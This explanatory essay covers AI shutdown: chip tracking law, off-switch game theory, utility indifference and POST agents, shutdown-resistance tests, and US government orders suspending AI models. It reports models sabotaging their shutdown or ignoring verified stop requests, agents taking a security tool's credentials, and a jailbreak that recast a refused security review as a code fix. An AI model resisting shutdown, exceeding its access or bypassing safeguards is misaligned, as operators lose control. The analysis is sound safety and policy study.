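The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that this version allowed a year instead of 180 days. She also objects that its inspections would be "periodic" and not necessarily random, which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived.

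In June, Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would make the Commerce Department require some reliable way of checking whether exported chips had reached a forbidden destination. The department could choose on-site inspections, regular assurances from trusted companies or electronic location checks, so electronic tracking wouldn't be compulsory for every chip. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States.

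The amendment doesn't require disabling either. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This is an overstatement, because the amendment only declines to require them, but the bill clearly doesn't mandate operating licences.

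To check a chip's location electronically, a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by getting a device nearer the server to answer with the chip's secret key.

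In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about Foster's account.

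NVIDIA's later actions support Foster. The company already had Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that can locate its chips. In November it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It then extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

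On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act had changed little in the negotiations, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

If it does, the US government may learn that a chip has turned up in China and still be unable to stop it. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip either. If someone later issued operating licences for chips, they could use location records to refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had failed its check. For now, the government can prosecute the smugglers or cut off their future supplies, but the chips they have already delivered will keep running.

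## Whether an AI system would let itself be switched off

An AI agent could resist being switched off, unlike a bomb, a factory machine or a chip. A smuggler may try to get round the lock on a chip, but the chip itself does nothing to escape it. An agent selects actions that serve a goal, and it usually can't reach the goal once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" from Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors.

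### The argument, premise by premise

1. The system picks whichever actions it predicts will best achieve its goals.
2. It can predict that someone may switch it off, and some of its available actions would make this less likely.
3. It would achieve its goals better if it kept running.
4. Nothing else in its goals, such as a value placed on obeying its operators, outweighs that gain.

If all four premises are true, the system will act to avoid shutdown, even without a fear of death or a survival instinct. A chess program doesn't satisfy the second premise, because it can only move pieces. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues expected trouble only from systems capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating their programmers or building other agents that have no off switch. The first premise is an idealisation. Language models learn from text and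 from feedback on their answers, and may not pursue any goal that consistently.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad mainly attacks the fourth premise. He points out that a system may have many goals, and respect for people's wishes could be one of them. He adds that a global catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals, so even a system that generally avoids shutdown might accept it if continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. This is a good reply to the claim that almost any advanced AI would resist shutdown to the point of disaster. It is less reassuring about smaller harms, such as a break-in at another company, which might not hinder the system's goals at all.

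Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show mathematically that AI systems are likely to resist shutdown. They assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have produced ideal behaviour in training. In a situation unlike any in training, it could then rank "off" and other lasting states in any order. If there are ten such states besides "off", it would prefer shutdown only about one time in eleven. Thorstad objects that real models carry lessons over to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. This seems to undermine the result. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that related theorems describe what most possible values would favour, which reveals little about an agent with particular values.

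### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a machine considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human, who either allows it or switches the machine off. The machine aims only to do what is good for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. Being off is worth 0.

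Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action being worth +10 and 0.1 to it being worth −5. A perfect human would allow the action if it was good and block it if it was bad. A fallible human makes the wrong choice one time in ten in either case.

- Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 on average.
- Deferring to the perfect human yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.
- Deferring to the fallible human yields 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−5) = 8.05.

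The machine therefore gains 0.5 by deferring to a human who never errs, because she stops it in the one case in ten where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might be either good or bad. The machine has no incentive to defer to the fallible human, because she blocks too many good actions. In this example, the incentive disappears once she errs more than about 5.3 per cent of the time.

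The result also depends on the stakes and on how unsure the machine is. If the bad outcome were worth −50, acting would yield 4 and deferring to the same fallible human would yield 7.6. With the original values but equal odds of a good or bad outcome, acting would yield 2.5 and deferring 4.25. But a machine that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance that she will err is a reason to bypass her.

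Sometimes an AI system is right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't make a machine safe by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be poor at choosing which action to propose, and would get worse as the number of possible actions grew.

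The game assumes that the human knows what the action is worth and that her decision is the machine's only source of information about it. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't, which can also change the machine's incentive to defer.

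### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The machine in the game is unsure what the human values, but the programmers have given it a sound way of learning this. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if they haven't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the game.)

In his example, a plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on what she wants, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The machine's formula for the plan's value subtracts 52 in the bad case. But one time in ten, a programmer has mistakenly written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the faulty machine values the bad case at 54. It then rates the plan above both the alternative and shutdown in either case. If she orders it to stop, her order may reveal which case applies, but the machine still has no reason to obey. The machine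 is faulty and the plan harmful 5 per cent of the time, which lowers her average outcome by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of the time she gains at most 2, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so she would do better not to use the machine.

Programmers can fix the problem in this example by making the machine obey every shutdown order automatically. The human then asks for the safe alternative, and orders a shutdown if the machine starts on the plan instead. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal in a way that the shutdown order can't stop, it will do so.

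Wrong starting beliefs can cause the same trouble as a wrong formula. A machine that has misunderstood what people value will probably also misunderstand why they are stopping it. This is a serious objection to relying on the machine's uncertainty alone, because operators need an off switch most when something else in the design has already failed.

### Compensating the machine for shutdown

Another approach is to ensure that the agent loses nothing by shutting down. Soares and colleagues imagine that programmers write one scoring rule for normal work and another for shutting down. If the score for shutting down is too low, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

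Utility indifference adjusts an agent's score so that it expects the same total whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and only 2 from shutting down, it receives a correction of 8 when the button is pressed. If it comes to expect 100 points from carrying on, the correction rises to 98. The agent then has no reason to give up even a few points to change the probability of a press. *Utility indifference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to a report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and calls it the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem.

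The correction has two known failures. One is that it gives the agent no reason to make the systems it builds obey the shutdown button. For example, an agent writing software to control machinery on a building site won't do the little extra work needed to make the machinery obey the button, because the correction compensates the agent for however badly a shutdown would go. *Human Control* (2023) avoids this gap in its definition of the problem by counting a system as off only when any agents it has created are off too, but a definition doesn't give the agent a reason to comply.

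The other failure is that the agent may arrange to be shut down when its luck is bad. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, so the correction would raise the score for tails to 10 as well. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead do damage whenever its luck was bad, so that people would switch it off.

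Soares and colleagues thought more careful reasoning about cause and effect might fix the problem with luck, but saw no easy fix for the neglect of other agents. Carey found that a simple version of the method is also fragile. It compensates the agent only once the agent reaches a point where the button works, so the agent may avoid that point for a trivial benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

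In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends the opposite approach of making shutdown the system's goal. Such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein argues that designers can overcome this danger.

### Thornley's theorems and proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how general these difficulties are. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions. In the first, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that:

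- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better result;
- swapping one prospect for another that it likes equally makes no difference to it;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it cares about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

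An agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects from shutdown will try to get it pressed. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it stays on and 0 if it is shut down, and tampering lowers the chance of a press from 30 to 10 per cent. Tampering raises its expected score from 7 to 9, so it would give up as much as 2 points to do it. *The Shutdown Problem* shows that more patient agents, which give more weight to distant results, will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

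Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might learn from a request that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it was defying the request, contrary to the last assumption. This explains how a well-trained agent could satisfy its operators without any special mathematics. But this explanation relies on the agent having learned to respect people's wishes, and operators also need to be able to stop an agent that hasn't.

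In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. These agents would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers collecting three coins in an hour to collecting two in an hour, but has no preference between either of these and collecting fifty in a day.

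Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. A shopper who values two phones equally will choose whichever is a pound cheaper, but someone who can't rank two careers usually won't be swayed by an extra pound in either. Similarly, a slightly better long trajectory shouldn't make a POST agent want to stay on. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to ignore the probabilities of different trajectory lengths when choosing what to do, so it should not give up anything to change them.

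In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. When two lengths are available, the agent earns the most reward by choosing each about half the time and working well in both. They measure the evenness of its choices in bits. An even split between two lengths scores 1, and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47.

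Thornley et al. first tested this method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned both to choose evenly and to collect coins well. Cullen and colleagues got nearly ideal results in such worlds with more advanced agents, then tried language models. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a summary of their work, describes today's agents as too weak to be an immediate threat. The method is meant for stronger future agents, and good results in small grid worlds are only weak evidence that it would work on them.

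The method also lowers performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or extend the run and collect 100. An ordinary agent takes the 100, while one that splits its choices evenly averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that such losses can be arbitrarily large, and thinks designers should find out how serious the problem is before accepting the losses. They should be much smaller where people, rather than the agent, decide how long it runs.

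### What models do in tests

Thorstad cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered with their own shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The most forceful instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

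Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still and found no resistance in the three models they tested. They suspected that the models had faced conflicting instructions and were trying to finish their task. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues used a single task in which carrying on did no harm. The results are therefore poor evidence of a drive to survive. An agent that misunderstands an order to stop is still a problem for an operator in an emergency, because it too keeps running, but clearer wording fixes confusion much more easily than it fixes a conflicting goal.

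Newer models generally do better. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven models' responses to requests to stop work on software tasks, 63,000 times in all. When the models could check whether a request was genuine, they failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives results for the set with the highest rate, and for a smaller test of forged requests:

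| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check available | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

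An agent that ignores a stop request it cannot verify may be showing sensible caution, since anyone who can slip text into its work could otherwise halt it. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine requests, but it also obeyed most forged ones. Signed requests help agents obey genuine requests and reject forged ones, but some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often citing unfinished work.

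Even a low rate of ignoring stop requests matters when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July 2026, had a 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring a stop request, three or four would probably carry on. If the chance were 11.7 per cent, about 140 would.

These tests measure only whether an agent complies after it receives a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent which manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

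### Where the switch should sit

A stop request typed into an agent's conversation works only if the model complies. OpenAI's Control Room instead makes the server withhold the model's replies, so it works whatever the model would have written. An emergency switch should also work without the model's compliance. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify rigorously and that still works when the rest of the system contains large errors.

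The module also has to run on machines and accounts that the agent can't control. This is hard to achieve. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. A switch that requires fresh permission to continue is safer than one that sends a stop command, because an agent that blocked the messages would stop itself. To keep running, it would have to forge the permission.

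An external off switch doesn't remove an agent's reasons to avoid being shut down. The agent could still mislead the people who decide whether to use the switch, or copy itself to computers that the switch doesn't control. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators and then rely on restraining it. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Their warning applies most strongly to systems more capable than the people guarding them. But nobody has yet shown that any method for removing the incentive is reliable, so developers who run agents today also need external restraints.

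Asking the agent to stop is still useful because a cooperative agent can finish or reverse a half-made change. An operator could send a signed request, wait 30 seconds, and then cut off the model whether or not the agent has replied. If the agent is already doing serious harm, the operator should skip the request.

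## Who may order a shutdown

The person who shuts down a misbehaving agent usually works for the company that runs it, but a government can also order a company to cut off access. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic closed both models to everyone to comply with a US Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later.

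### A letter on a Friday evening

Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

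Accounts of the following day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" and was told nothing more about it. Both accounts could be true if officials thought they were making a reasonable request and Anthropic thought it was a demand without evidence.

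The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, applied "until further notice" and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

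Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm says no one had used these grounds before to require a licence for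 every foreign person in the world, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, but a customer who sends a prompt never receives the weights. Some answers might count as exports if they contain information needed to build a regulated cyberweapon. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce has to either treat access to the running model as an export or show that Anthropic's safeguards let too many dangerous answers through.

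BIS's past advice makes the first option difficult. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over a network is not an export, provided they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

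Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ready-to-run software, from which a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exempt such software. If the risk of reconstruction doesn't make the software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of imitation should make a model's replies one.

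The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block.

The order went through less review than an application from Anthropic for a licence to serve a foreign customer would have. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter ordering the ban and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications.

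Members of Congress were uneasy about how far the power might extend. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), dated 18 June, called the order a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole industry. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had ways to limit a model's spread if they didn't use the scheme, which makes it considerably less voluntary.

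### What Amazon had found

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, to assess Amazon's report. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, the report described researchers giving several models open-source code with known flaws, along with code in which they had planted flaws, and asking for a security review. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked it to fix the code.

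This got past the safeguards, and the model identified several flaws. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

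Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which David Sacks gave the administration's side. He said the bypass breached the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and they imposed the export control "reluctantly" after he refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on 12 June, the day before Sacks's post, described the government's evidence as only a verbal account of a narrow bypass. The company argued that recalling a model for a fault of this size would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

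Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have extracted from Fable 5, because the underlying model can do far more than Haiku. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and Moussouris considered the work ordinary defence. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and chose the reviewer.

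The government's case is harder to assess because little of it is public. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company changed them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is compatible with the order, since even very strong safeguards might not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model. Semafor reported another possible reason for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never mentioned this in their talks about the bypass.

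Anthropic has the better argument about the bypass, based on what the two sides have published. A shutdown might have been reasonable if officials were acting on secret intelligence about China. But in that case fixing the bypass wouldn't have removed the danger, yet Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed it.

### The cost to defenders

The order took Mythos 5 away from the vetted cyber defenders who had been using it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. Mozilla's Firefox team had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release.

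By late May, Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and the projects had fixed 97 of them, or about 6 per cent. Krikorian himself says there are too few people to sort and repair flaws. On these figures, 18 days without a tool for finding more flaws may have harmed defenders less than those who protested suggested. But a model can also help with repairs, and the request that had alarmed the government was one to repair code.

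The order probably did little to hold back attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested models on a simulated multi-step attack, and GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover, completed it in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten, a difference that could easily be luck. The test didn't include Mythos 5, which may be more capable, so the order might still have kept some capability from attackers.

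Foreign governments learned that Washington could cut off their access to Mythos. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that others could unplug a country in that position overnight. Some of these governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems, so a shutdown order can weaken a country that had no say in it.

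### How service came back

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter cited "significant progress" in the talks, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone, despite all its safeguards. This makes sense if the government trusted its knowledge of who the users were more than it trusted the safeguards.

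Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the dispute still inconveniences legitimate users. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that BIS had re-evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands.

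The promises go well beyond repairing one fault. A company whose main product is switched off will agree to a great deal, so officials who can decide alone when an order ends can use the order to obtain things they couldn't otherwise require. These promises seem sensible, but officials might use the same power to demand unreasonable ones.

### A supplier that might switch off its customer

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had worried that Anthropic might cut off the armed forces' access to its AI, as Commerce later made it do to everyone else. The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it thought Claude couldn't yet do such work safely and that surveillance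 law hadn't caught up with AI.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide its services. These threats don't fit together well, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

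Most of the public evidence on this comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that was controlled by a hostile party and might contain hidden biases or back doors.

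Anthropic answered by describing how the military's version works. Once the company hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see the military's prompts. The model doesn't change by itself, so Anthropic can update it only by delivering a whole new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before use. A monitor scores the risk of each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The two disputed restrictions existed only as written terms, with no technical enforcement.

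The government offered nothing to rebut this, and it eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It then raised a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivering it. Any supplier could in principle do this, and testing might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The court found that the government had singled out Anthropic for its public criticism, which made the measures unlawful retaliation, and that Hegseth had also broken the law on supply chain risks. A related case was still before the appeals court in Washington, D.C.

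One episode in the court papers resembles an emergency override. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander would have waited for a private company's approval, much as a missile crew waits for a code from headquarters. But no technical lock enforced the restriction, so a commander who couldn't reach the company could have gone ahead and left any contract dispute for later.

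A few months later, in early June, the administration responded to the Pentagon's fear with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or degrade an AI system that national security personnel depend on. Just Security points out that within days the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way.

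The two disputes differed in who ran the model. Anthropic ran Fable 5 and could shut it down in an evening. It doesn't run the military's Claude, so if that model began to act dangerously, the company could only advise the Pentagon to switch it off. Protecting a customer from its supplier requires giving the customer the kill switch, but the customer may be slower to notice a fault and more reluctant to shut the model down.

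### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. A company is covered if it operates such a system, or something built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, provided that the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

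Each covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Regulators would also have to consider whether to require gentler measures, such as throttling, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened:

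- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator didn't intend, which killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- it escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

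The last trigger is far easier to meet than the one about deaths and damage. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", even if no one is harmed. An agent at a power company might qualify if it ignored an instruction and tidied the wrong folder. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The triggers are narrow in that they all require something to have happened already. If engineers found that a model was about to escape, the Secretary would have to wait. The Amazon report probably wouldn't have been enough for an order either, since it described people getting a model to answer questions, not a model escaping its operators. The bill would add a more orderly procedure than the export letter, but it wouldn't stop Commerce from sending another one.

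A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and the system's records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify this, for example by audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

The bill may also conflict with NSPM-11. Read literally, the bill requires a company like Anthropic to be able to stop its covered technology wherever it runs, with no exception for military systems. Under the memorandum, suppliers should not have that ability unless the government approves. A switch that needed both the company's key and the Pentagon's might satisfy both texts, but it would not work if either key was unavailable.

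### Appeals and fines

A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the petition would count as refused. If the bill had governed the June order, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to petition. Had it filed at the deadline, the Secretary would have had until the following Friday to answer.

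The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill doesn't give users that right, so a hospital that depended on the model, or a customer like Legion LegalTech, would have to rely on the developer to appeal.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher fine would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and the company might choose to pay it rather than shut down. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

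A clause near the end of the bill could weaken all this, because a technical defect that leads to a violation doesn't count as one if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary orders a shutdown and the switch fails because of a software fault nobody knew about, the company could apparently repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. The clause is reasonable for paperwork but badly suited to an emergency control, especially as the bill doesn't explicitly require companies to test their switches beforehand.

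### Three cases that strain the wording

Open-weight models pose the first difficulty. A company that only publishes weights may not be covered, depending on whether a download site counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service and whether the company earns enough from the model. A company that also sells a hosted version may well be covered. It can stop that version but not the copies that other people run, so it couldn't comply if a regulator took the duty to mean every copy. The bill leaves room to avoid this, because when updating the definitions the Secretary must consider how developers make weights available. The bill could also cover a large cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model and earns enough from it.

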